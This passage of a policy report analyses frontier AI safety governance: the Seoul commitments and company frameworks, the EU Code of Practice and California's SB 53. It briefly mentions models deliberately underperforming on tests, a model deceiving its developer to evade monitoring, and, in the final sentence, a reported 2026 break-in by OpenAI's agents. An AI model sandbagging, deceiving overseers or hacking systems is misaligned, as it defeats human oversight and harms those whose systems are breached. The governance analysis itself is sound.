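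Governments might have gone further and helped set the thresholds. At the end of the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds before the Paris meeting, according to Freshfields' *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024). The companies' own text also said they should define thresholds with input from their home governments "as appropriate".

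But the company policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) still set different thresholds. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI asks how much a model would help a novice compared with the tools available in 2021, while Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model first, Meta's threshold becomes harder to reach, but OpenAI's does not change.

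### Who published a framework

Only three of the original signatories had a detailed framework before the summit. By May 2025, 12 companies had one, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2025* dates more than half of these frameworks to 2025. Some companies published theirs at the last moment. Painter said that companies had been publishing over the previous two days and that he expected more the next morning.

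The nine newcomers were Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA and xAI. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had published nothing: Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and all three Chinese signatories, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts those two as failures, for a total of eight of the 20 signatories.

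Some of the published frameworks also lack parts of what the companies promised at Seoul. METR's December 2025 comparison found capability thresholds in nine of the 12, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six of the 20 signatories (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) had published all three, the core of what they agreed to.

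### What the compliance studies found

The companies' promises were open to doubt even in May 2024. Four developers had agreed at Bletchley to let the British AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of them had not yet given the institute pre-release access.

Wang and colleagues made the most systematic check of the White House commitments. They turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company limits access to its model weights to relevant staff, and searched for public evidence from each of the 16 signatories up to the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed 76% of the time. The whole team settled their disagreements.

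The average score was about 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest at 13%. The average for protecting model weights was only 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. These figures measure disclosure, so a company that protected its weights well but didn't disclose it would also score zero. Scores for marking AI-made content were too high, because companies that made no images or audio passed automatically.

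The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, some of the apparent compliance is work the companies would have done anyway.

The most detailed assessment of the Seoul frameworks is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025). They work at SaferAI, a non-profit that helped write G42's framework. They scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups. Anthropic scored 26% on identifying risks, 21% on analysing them, 41% on treating them and 49% on governing the process, for an overall score of 34%.

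That was the highest of the 12 scores. OpenAI scored 33%, the median was 18%, and Cohere came last with 8%. Stelling and colleagues deliberately made the benchmark demanding and describe it as an aspiration rather than a standard that companies can already meet. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%, which means much of the shortfall is a matter of choice. The study does not test whether companies follow their own documents.

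Several of the weakest areas were ones covered by specific Seoul promises. The signatories had agreed that it should be possible to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, yet all 12 companies scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms that outsiders could check. Most used phrases such as "may consider" about pausing development, and usually left the final decision to their executives. None promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

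Government pressure seems to have produced more frameworks, but weaker ones. The three companies that had frameworks before Seoul have a median score of 33% in this study, compared with 16% for the nine whose frameworks came later. Part of the gap may reflect how close each company is to the frontier, since a company with less capable models has less reason to plan for catastrophe.

### How companies loosened their frameworks

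Some companies weakened their commitments after publishing them. xAI released a draft framework in February 2025 and a revised version in August. Stelling and colleagues found that xAI promised outside red-teaming of its safeguards in the draft, but in August said only that it "may" show outside testers fuller versions of its publications. xAI also changed a promise to notify law enforcement immediately into something it "may" do. It removed the draft's specific capability thresholds too, after its Grok 4 model, released in July, had exceeded the ones for cyberattacks.

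Google DeepMind made less obvious changes in version 3.0 of its framework. Version 2.0 set one threshold at AI that substantially accelerated AI research, for instance by doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress, but version 3.0 referred only to "historical rates". The new version also replaced the names of three internal safety councils with "appropriate governance function" and allowed the company to justify a release by comparing its risks with those of competitors' models. It was still the only one of the 12 frameworks to cover all four kinds of risk that Stelling and colleagues looked for: weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research.

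Neither company explained its changes clearly, so outsiders cannot easily tell a correction from a retreat. A company's internal practice may also be stronger than a vaguer document suggests.

Anthropic made the largest change and explained it at length. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. That commitment had been the boldest part of the 2023 policy, and the Seoul text contains a version of it. Anthropic has revised the policy four times since version 3.0, reaching version 3.4, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

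It is debatable whether this breaks the Seoul commitments. The signatories said they could change their approaches if they gave public reasons, which Anthropic did. But that flexibility covers how a company meets the three outcomes. The first outcome includes a promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay above the company's thresholds, and that promise is weaker if the company keeps it only when its rivals do the same.

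METR had anticipated this problem. According to Painter, its original proposal let a developer continue if it believed that the risk from other companies' AI was already intolerable and that stopping would make matters worse. The developer would have to notify the authorities, call for government intervention and be open with the public about the danger. Earlier versions of company frameworks contained similar exceptions. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, for instance, allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones had already created the risk.

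A government can address this difficulty by binding all competitors at once, but the British and South Korean governments did not try to at Seoul. When Computer Weekly asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, a spokesperson replied that the agreements "speak for themselves".

### Official initiative or self-regulation?

On one reading, public bodies initiated a safeguard against catastrophe at Seoul. Two governments persuaded companies from several continents to accept the same terms, and nine of those companies then wrote their first frameworks, many of them close to the official deadline. Competition alone had led to only three frameworks in the previous eight months. Some of the nine companies might have written one anyway, since the EU's duties for the most capable models were due to start in August 2025, but the timing suggests that the summit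 made a difference.

The commitments can also be read as industry self-regulation presented under government names. Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the Seoul process as part of "industry-led efforts" and notes that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, signed a similar domestic pledge in December 2024. OpenAI's head of global affairs welcomed the commitments as a way to spread practices like its own Preparedness Framework. Companies also chose their own thresholds and could later rewrite them without asking either government.

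The two readings are compatible, because the first is about who started the collective promise and the second is about who controlled its content. The five roles keep those apart:

- The British and South Korean governments initiated the joint commitment, although METR and Anthropic had started the practice.
- Authorship was shared. METR supplied the central idea, companies and the White House supplied most of the rest, and British officials had already put it into a general form. Each company wrote its own framework.
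- Nothing made the commitments legally binding. A company that broke them risked its reputation, at least until the EU and California turned the publication of a framework into a legal matter.
- The companies implemented them, with help from METR and the British institute.
- Nobody enforced them. METR, SaferAI and other non-profits tracked compliance but could only publicise what they found.

The Seoul commitments are therefore a weaker exception to the split than the AI Act. They fit the majority reading, on which developers produced most safeguards against catastrophe, if the companies' freedom to decide and change the content matters more than the governments' role in organising the signatures. They fit the authorship reading less well, because a non-profit devised the central idea before any developer adopted it.

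The timing of the White House commitments makes them a better counterexample than the Seoul ones. Seven companies agreed to them at the government's request two months before Anthropic published the first framework, and they included red-teaming for chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber risks. The first-mover reading holds only if a promise to test for a danger counts as a different safeguard from a plan for what to do when the test finds one.

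## Who wrote the EU Code of Practice, and how much came from company frameworks?

The AI Act leaves the details of its systemic-risk duties to a code of practice. The European Commission published the Code on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties took effect. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for every developer of general-purpose models. The Safety and Security chapter, which deals with catastrophic risk, is only for developers of the most capable models.

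Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that following it is an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories have less paperwork and more legal certainty than developers that prove compliance in other ways. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this benefit a "presumption of conformity". But the drafters, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), state in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, so the Commission could still find that a signatory had broken the law.

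### How the drafting worked

The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting. It appointed 13 experts to lead four working groups, and nine of them wrote the Safety and Security chapter. The three chairs among the nine were Matthias Samwald, Marietje Schaake and Yoshua Bengio, who had argued in 2023 for duties on foundation models. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists independence and having no financial interests among the selection criteria.

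Work on the Code began in September 2024, with about 1,000 participants. The chairs received 427 submissions to an opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. They published the third draft in March 2025 and finished the Code ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May.

Developers also had their own workshops with the chairs. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) promised developers more of these workshops, but said only that the chairs planned to invite civil society organisations to some. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, found that American companies made up nearly half of those invited to the developers' workshops. About 350 other organisations had to rely on working groups and large online meetings,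 where they could not unmute themselves or post comments. They submitted questions in advance and voted on which the organisers should answer. Civil society groups got one workshop, after the third draft, and a participant from the rights group Article 19 said the organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

Google had the opposite complaint. In January 2025 it told the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed model developers.

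The two campaign groups also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. One of the consultancies, Wavestone, won a Microsoft partner award while working on the Code. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that the groups were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman. Insiders told Corporate Europe Observatory that the consultants mostly handled meetings and communications but also summarised written comments for the drafters.

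Developers may have had another advantage near the end of the drafting. *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025) accused the Commission of giving a few leading American companies privileged access. After the Code was published, several members of the European Parliament complained of last-minute cuts to public transparency and weaker rules on assessing risk. According to Andrews's *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they said that most developers had reportedly seen the full final draft, while nobody had consulted Parliament.

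Industry was still unhappy with the final Code. CCIA Europe, a technology trade association, called it a "disproportionate burden" in its statement *AI Act* (2025). Euronews (2025) reported that the US government had also written to the Commission to object to the Code.

The wording of the chapter is better evidence of who influenced it than complaints from both sides or access to the chairs. Both sides may complain about a text that favors one of them, and people with access to the chairs may not have influenced what they wrote.

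### What the chapter requires

The third draft had 16 safety commitments. The final chapter has ten, and the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces them in full.

A signatory starts by writing a safety and security framework that explains how it will assess risks and decide whether they are acceptable. It must also estimate when its models will exceed their highest risk level so far. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of approving it, and review the framework at least once a year.

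Before releasing a model, the signatory must identify the systemic risks it poses. Four are compulsory:

- **Weapons:** the model could make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control:** people could lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down the model reliably.
- **Cyber offence:** the model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks.
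- **Harmful manipulation:** someone could use the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The signatory must also look for other systemic risks to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society. For each one it finds, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Testers must elicit at least as much capability from the model as a likely attacker could, and reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms.

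The signatory then compares the results with risk tiers it defined in advance. The tiers for the four compulsory risks must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. The comparison must also include a safety margin. For example, if a developer sets a tier at the point where a model could guide a novice through making a known pathogen, a model that scores just below that point may still be unacceptable, because the tests may have missed some of its abilities and users may get round its safeguards. If the risk is unacceptable, the signatory must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, add protections and repeat the assessment.

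Possible protections include filtering training data, training the model to refuse some requests and releasing it in stages. Security measures must protect the model's weights from insiders and from outside attackers who do not work for a state. The chapter defines these outside attackers as roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one anyone can already download.

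By the time a model goes on sale, the signatory should have given the AI Office a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable and what would invalidate that judgement. The report must include at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office can let a signatory acting in good faith submit the full report up to 15 business days late if the signatory sends an interim version.

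Independent evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to or safer than one already assessed, or the signatory searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. After release, signatories must give outside researchers free access for further testing. They may not retaliate against researchers who follow the rules or, normally, delay publication of the researchers' findings by more than 30 business days.

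When a signatory learns or reasonably suspects that its model contributed to a serious incident, it has a fixed time to send the authorities a first report:

| Type of incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

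The public sees much less, because signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET criticised this limit because it makes outside scrutiny harder.

### What came from the companies

The chairs openly used company frameworks as a model. In an explainer published with the third draft, they said they wanted to ease compliance by adopting an approach that "many companies are already using". *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a protest letter from the 5Rights Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and others, quotes the explainer and lists the nine company frameworks it cited, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

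Anthropic's 2023 policy shows what changed when a company's practice became part of the Code.

| Measure | Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Code of Practice, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests during development | Every three months and after each fourfold rise in effective compute | At points the developer chooses and justifies |
| Safety margin | Aims for a sixfold margin in effective compute | "Appropriate for the systemic risk" |
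| Stopping rule | Pause training if protections are not ready | Do not develop, release or use a model unless its risks are acceptable |
| Outside evaluation | ARC Evals helped develop some of the tests | Independent evaluators must test the model, with two exceptions |

The Code is vaguer than Anthropic's policy about when to test and how large the safety margin should be. That may be hard to avoid in a text meant for companies with different models and training methods.

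The Code's stopping rule is similar to Anthropic's but has outlasted it. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. As a signatory of the Code, it is still committed to going ahead only if it finds the risks acceptable, and the Code makes no express exception for a developer whose rivals carry on. Anthropic sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but it has to justify them and give the AI Office an explanation of any changes.

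The Code's requirement for outside evaluation is clearly stricter than the Seoul commitments, which did not require companies to involve outsiders. None of the 12 company frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined had an equivalent to the Code's protection for evaluators who publish their findings.

The Code's model reports are partly borrowed from company practice. In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker described them as basically the "system cards" that companies write for new models. But the Code requires signatories to give the report to a regulator, redacting it only for national security, and to supply more test samples if the regulator asks.

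The incident deadlines have a public origin, since three of the four match those the AI Act already set for high-risk AI systems. The security rules share a source with company practice. The Code cites RAND's work on securing model weights, and researchers on that project had advised Anthropic on its 2023 policy.

Assessments differ on how much the chapter added. The Ada Lovelace Institute said that the third draft largely drew on companies' existing practices and voluntary commitments, which made it more useful for compliance than for raising standards. CSET found the final chapter far more rigorous than current practice, especially because companies had mostly not defined acceptable risk. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) predicted that it would make companies safer. These judgements are compatible if the Code took its method from the companies' documents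 and required companies to apply it more thoroughly than they had.

Since then, the Code has also served as a source for a framework. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)*, published in November 2025 as an example for developers, draws primarily on the Code and only secondarily on company policies.

### What happened to discrimination

The second draft, published in December 2024, separated systemic risks, which every signatory had to assess, from a weaker category of "additional risks for consideration". The compulsory list included "large-scale, illegal discrimination". Google and Microsoft each asked for that risk to become optional, using identical wording in lobbying papers obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory.

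The third draft moved discrimination to an appendix of risks for "potential consideration". The appendix also covered other threats to fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. Developers would have to assess these risks only if they were reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

The change may have been a response to lobbying, but there was also a legal argument for it. On a strict reading, the AI Act's definition of systemic risk excludes ordinary bias, which smaller models also show. Supporters of the third draft also argued that companies building products on a model were better able to handle risks to rights.

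The civil society groups replied that some of those risks come from how developers train a model, and that the Act requires developers to assess them regardless of other companies' duties. People who had negotiated the Act for Parliament and the Spanish presidency raised similar concerns with the Commission.

The final chapter partly reversed the change. When signatories look for risks beyond the compulsory four, they must now draw on a list of examples that includes discrimination, privacy, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, said he and his colleagues had secured important protections for fundamental rights. But a risk still counts as systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, so a developer can consider discrimination and conclude that it does not qualify.

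The incident rules cover present harm more directly. For example, they apply to serious harm to a person's mental health, so a chatbot's role in a teenager's self-harm could trigger a report if the underlying model was advanced enough for the chapter to apply.

The compulsory list closely resembles OpenAI's December 2023 framework, which tracked cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. According to the civil society letter, only one of the company frameworks cited by the chairs meaningfully addressed human rights and child sexual abuse. The drafters therefore reproduced many of the companies' priorities, putting catastrophic risks first and leaving most present harms to each developer's judgement.

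### Who signed

By September 2026, a European Commission page listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, as well as Aleph Alpha, which had campaigned against the compute threshold in 2023. The page had listed 28 companies in April, but eight small firms had since disappeared from it and one company had joined.

The chapter does not apply to most signatories, because they do not make models that are advanced enough. The chairs wrote it assuming that it would apply to only 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models could pass the Act's compute threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold.

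xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it has to show that it meets the transparency and copyright duties by other means. Copyright had been the most contentious subject in the drafting, according to a participant quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory, who said that resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to" it.

Meta refused to sign any of the Code. In early 2025, a confidential Meta lobbying paper had called the second draft "regulatory overreach" and a threat to AI innovation in the EU. Meta also argued publicly that the requirements went beyond the AI Act. It had signed the Seoul commitments and published its own framework, so it was willing to promise some of the same things when it could set the terms. xAI signed only part of the Code, which suggests that Meta could have accepted the safety chapter without the copyright rules. Meta still has to comply with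 the Act, and CSET expects the Code to indicate how much the Commission will demand of companies that choose another route.

### Filling in the five roles

EU legislators initiated the Code by providing for it in the AI Act, and the AI Office organised the drafting. The Act makes the Code binding only indirectly, since a developer can refuse to sign it but must still meet the Act's underlying duties. Developers implement the Code with help from independent evaluators. Developers also have a say in how it works in practice through a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs.

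The AI Office is responsible for enforcing the Code. *From Code to Compliance*, an analysis by the European think tank interface, argues that the Code's success will depend on political will and on whether officials have the capacity to enforce it. The chairs had similar concerns when they finished, and supported a proposal to expand the office's AI safety unit to 100 staff.

Authorship is the hardest role to assign. Nine independent experts wrote the chapter, but they took its basic method and most of its risk priorities from company frameworks, which had built on METR's ideas. This borrowing gives some support to the authorship reading of the split. But the experts also added compulsory outside evaluation and protection for outside researchers, and adapted incident deadlines from EU law. These additions include some of the chapter's main duties, and the trade association and government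 that opposed the Code clearly thought it demanded more than companies were already doing.

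## Is California's SB 53 a public safeguard or company practice written into law?

SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, requires California's largest AI developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. In the EU, by contrast, a developer can refuse to sign the Code of Practice and try to satisfy the AI Act in another way. But SB 53 lets developers decide most of what their frameworks say, so it is debatable whether California produced a safeguard or put legal force behind one that companies had already produced.

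### SB 1047 and the veto

California's legislature first tried a much stricter bill, SB 1047. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it in February 2024, and both houses had passed it by the end of August, according to LegiPlex (2024), a bill-tracking site. It would have applied to models that used more than 10^26 FLOP and cost over $100 million to train.

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's (2025) analysis of SB 53, that bill would have required developers to have a safety protocol and a way to shut the whole system down before training a model. It would also have banned them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk and required them to hire an outside auditor. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to check whether customers planned to train a covered model. A new state board would have set auditing standards and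 updated the list of covered models. Fines for a first offence could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or $10 million for $100 million of computing.

The Carnegie Endowment notes that critics objected to the new liability, the shutdown requirement and the checks on cloud customers. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds that critics thought a full shutdown capability was technically infeasible and would hinder open-source work.

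Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. The governor argued in the veto message that rules for only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous. Newsom also objected that the bill's rules did not depend on whether anyone would use a system in a high-risk setting. Germany, France and Italy had made a similar argument against the AI Act's rules on models. But Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

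Newsom then commissioned a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Its report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Companies would disclose how they manage risk, and outsiders would check those disclosures with help from incident reports, whistleblowers and independent evaluators.

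### How SB 53 shrank

Senator Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025. In a July press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he announced transparency duties drawn from the working group's report.

The advocacy groups Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. Anthropic is the only frontier developer on the committee's list of more than 50 supporters. The list also includes AI safety groups such as Redwood Research, trade unions, and campaigners on children and media such as Common Sense Media. So some of the groups best known for fighting present harms also backed a law on catastrophic risk.

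The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, the Chamber of Progress and other business associations opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose European branch had criticised the EU Code, said they would oppose it unless the legislature amended it. They called a $1 million fine excessive for a possible paperwork error and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes. They also argued that small companies can build dangerous models, and the governor's own working group had cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's size.

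The legislature made large concessions after the committee first approved the bill:

| Subject | Earlier version of SB 53 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Compulsory from 2030 | Not required |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Updating who is covered | Attorney General could do it by regulation | Department of Technology advises the legislature |
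| Maximum fine | $10 million | $1 million |
| Critical safety incidents | Some counted without actual harm | Most count only if harm results |
| Whistleblower protection | Covered contractors | Excludes contractors |
| Risk assessments for internal use of models | Public disclosure | Confidential summaries for the state |

The committee wrote that these changes addressed opponents' concerns, while *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Of these changes, removing the audits most weakened the "verify" half of the working group's approach. The Senate passed an early version 37 to 0 and the final version 29 to 8 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*, 2025).

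### What the statute requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces most of the law. The law applies to "frontier developers", which have trained or started to train a model using more than 10^26 FLOP, counting the compute for any later fine-tuning. DLA Piper (2025) notes that President Biden's now-rescinded executive order used the same threshold. The largest Llama 3.1 model is above the EU's threshold but below California's. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

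The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes in a single incident. One is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do at least one of the following:

- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
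- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

A fall in share prices does not count as damage. The definition also excludes risks from information that is already public in much the same form.

SB 53's threshold of fifty casualties is far lower than the thousands of deaths in Anthropic's 2023 definition of catastrophic risk. But the law leaves out discrimination, abuse imagery and most other present harms, so it focuses more narrowly on catastrophic risk than the AI Act does.

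A large developer must describe in its framework how it approaches ten subjects, including its thresholds for spotting dangerous capabilities, the protections it applies, its use of outside evaluators, the security of its model weights and the risks of using its own models internally. It must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

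Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new model or substantially modifies an existing one. A basic report contains little more than the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. A company can put all this in the system card it would have published anyway. It can redact trade secrets and security details if it keeps the unredacted text for five years.

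Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They do this every three months unless they specify another reasonable schedule.

All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must also alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Loss of control over a model and theft of its weights qualify only if they cause death or bodily injury. A developer whose model weights were stolen would normally have nothing to report if nobody was hurt, whereas the EU Code gives its signatories five days to report such a theft. A model's deception of its developer to get round controls or monitoring counts even without an injury, if it happens outside a test designed to provoke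 it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. A developer may not stop them from reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager, or punish them for doing so. If an employee shows that such a report contributed to retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments for narrowing who qualifies. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law to report violations.

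### Two developers with the same model

Suppose two independent companies each train a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. One had $600 million in revenue last year and the other had $100 million. Both are frontier developers, but only the first is a large frontier developer.

| Duty | $600 million | $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework, follow it and explain material changes | Yes | No |
| Publish a basic transparency report at release | Yes | Yes |
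| Add summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments | Yes | No |
| Send the state summaries of internal-use risks | Yes | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially false statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Protect covered whistleblowers and tell them their rights | Yes | Yes |
| Run an anonymous internal reporting channel | Yes | No |
| Fine for a breach of the transparency and reporting rules | Up to $1 million per violation | None |

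The last row follows from the enacted text of SB 53, which provides fines only for large developers. The law requires the smaller company to report an incident but does not let the state fine it for failing to do so. Its employees could still sue over retaliation.

The models are identical, so their level of danger can't explain why the companies' duties differ. In the EU, both companies would presumptively owe the full systemic-risk duties, because their models are fifty times over the compute threshold and the Act has no revenue test.

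California's maximum fine for each violation is about 0.17% of the larger company's annual revenue. At the AI Act's 3%, the maximum would be $18 million.

### The codification argument

If SB 53 only turned existing company practice into a legal duty, it would be weak evidence against the split. The argument has four premises:

1. The law's central demand is that a large developer have a safety framework and follow it.
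2. The company writes the framework and chooses its thresholds and protections.
3. The leading companies already had frameworks before the law required them.
4. Whoever decides what a protection consists of is its producer.

It follows that developers still produce the safeguard, even though the state now insists on it.

The second and third premises are well supported. According to the Assembly committee, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". The Carnegie Endowment likewise describes requirements that companies can fill in as they establish best practices. In the text of the law, the legislature found that the major developers had already made published frameworks an industry best practice. Anthropic wrote to the committee that the bill would "formalize practices" that the company and many other frontier developers already followed, and cited its Responsible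 Scaling Policy and system cards.

The first premise leaves out a good deal of what SB 53 does. The law requires companies to report to a state emergency office, something company policies and system cards do not do, and it gives employees a right to sue, which voluntary practice cannot. The three associations that wanted amendments called the quarterly summaries of internal risk "unnecessary" and said that existing law already protected whistleblowers. Public officials and outside experts designed these catastrophic-risk duties and much of the industry resisted them, which counts against the authorship reading.

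Whether even the framework requirement counts as company practice depends on the fourth premise. The best reply to that premise is that legal force changes what a framework is. Before the law, a developer that ignored its own framework risked embarrassment, but now the Attorney General can sue a large developer for failing to follow its framework. The developer also violates the law if it makes a materially false statement about its compliance, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

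The law also makes it harder to abandon a promise quietly. In 2025, xAI and Google DeepMind weakened parts of their frameworks without clearly explaining why. A large developer that makes a material change of this kind must now publish its reasons within 30 days. Outsiders can then challenge them, and competitors have less cause to suspect the developer of secretly reducing its precautions. Anthropic similarly warned in its letter that without the law, competition could push companies to scale back their safety and disclosure programmes.

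Finally, the duty applies whether or not a company volunteers. Seoul signatories that never published a framework would have to publish one if they met both of California's thresholds. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

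This reply has limits, though, because SB 53 requires a developer to explain changes to its commitments but does not prevent them. A developer could drop a commitment to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, as long as it published its reasons. The law could therefore stop a developer from breaking a promise, but not from withdrawing it first.

The threat of a fine may encourage companies to make weaker promises. A company that commits to a specific test every three months can be caught missing one, but a company that says it "may" run tests has little to breach. The law doesn't penalise this vagueness because it sets no minimum standard. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law makes companies disclose their intentions, but that catastrophic risk calls for verified compliance. It adds that SB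 1047's audits, release ban and regulatory board would have scored better.

The reply about companies without frameworks may also matter less than it seems, because the revenue threshold exempts small developers even if their models are as powerful as the leaders'. Most companies with enough revenue to be covered and the ability to train such models already had a framework.

So the fourth premise is too strong, because a promise a state can enforce is a different safeguard from one a company can ignore. But how different depends on how specific the company chooses to make the promise.

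### The first year

*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment study by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, reviews the choices California faced in implementing SB 53. It describes the law as a "critical first step", meant to generate evidence for later policy. The law lets companies design their own risk management and gives public bodies a role in checking the results.

A year after the law passed, the system for checking companies was still unfinished. The study treats basic matters as design choices for early implementation, including which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident information. It finds that California needs more capacity to evaluate models and must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Another open question is how to respond if AI systems start doing AI research without people.

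Cuéllar, who co-wrote the study, had helped lead the governor's working group and has since joined Anthropic. Another co-author now works at the Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group has moved to OpenAI. These ties to the subject make the study's list of gaps more persuasive than its support for the general approach.

Outsiders can see little of what developers told the state in that first year. Incident reports, internal-risk summaries and whistleblower reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's first anonymised summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are not due until 2027. The reporting threshold has already drawn criticism because officials said a 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents fell below it (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

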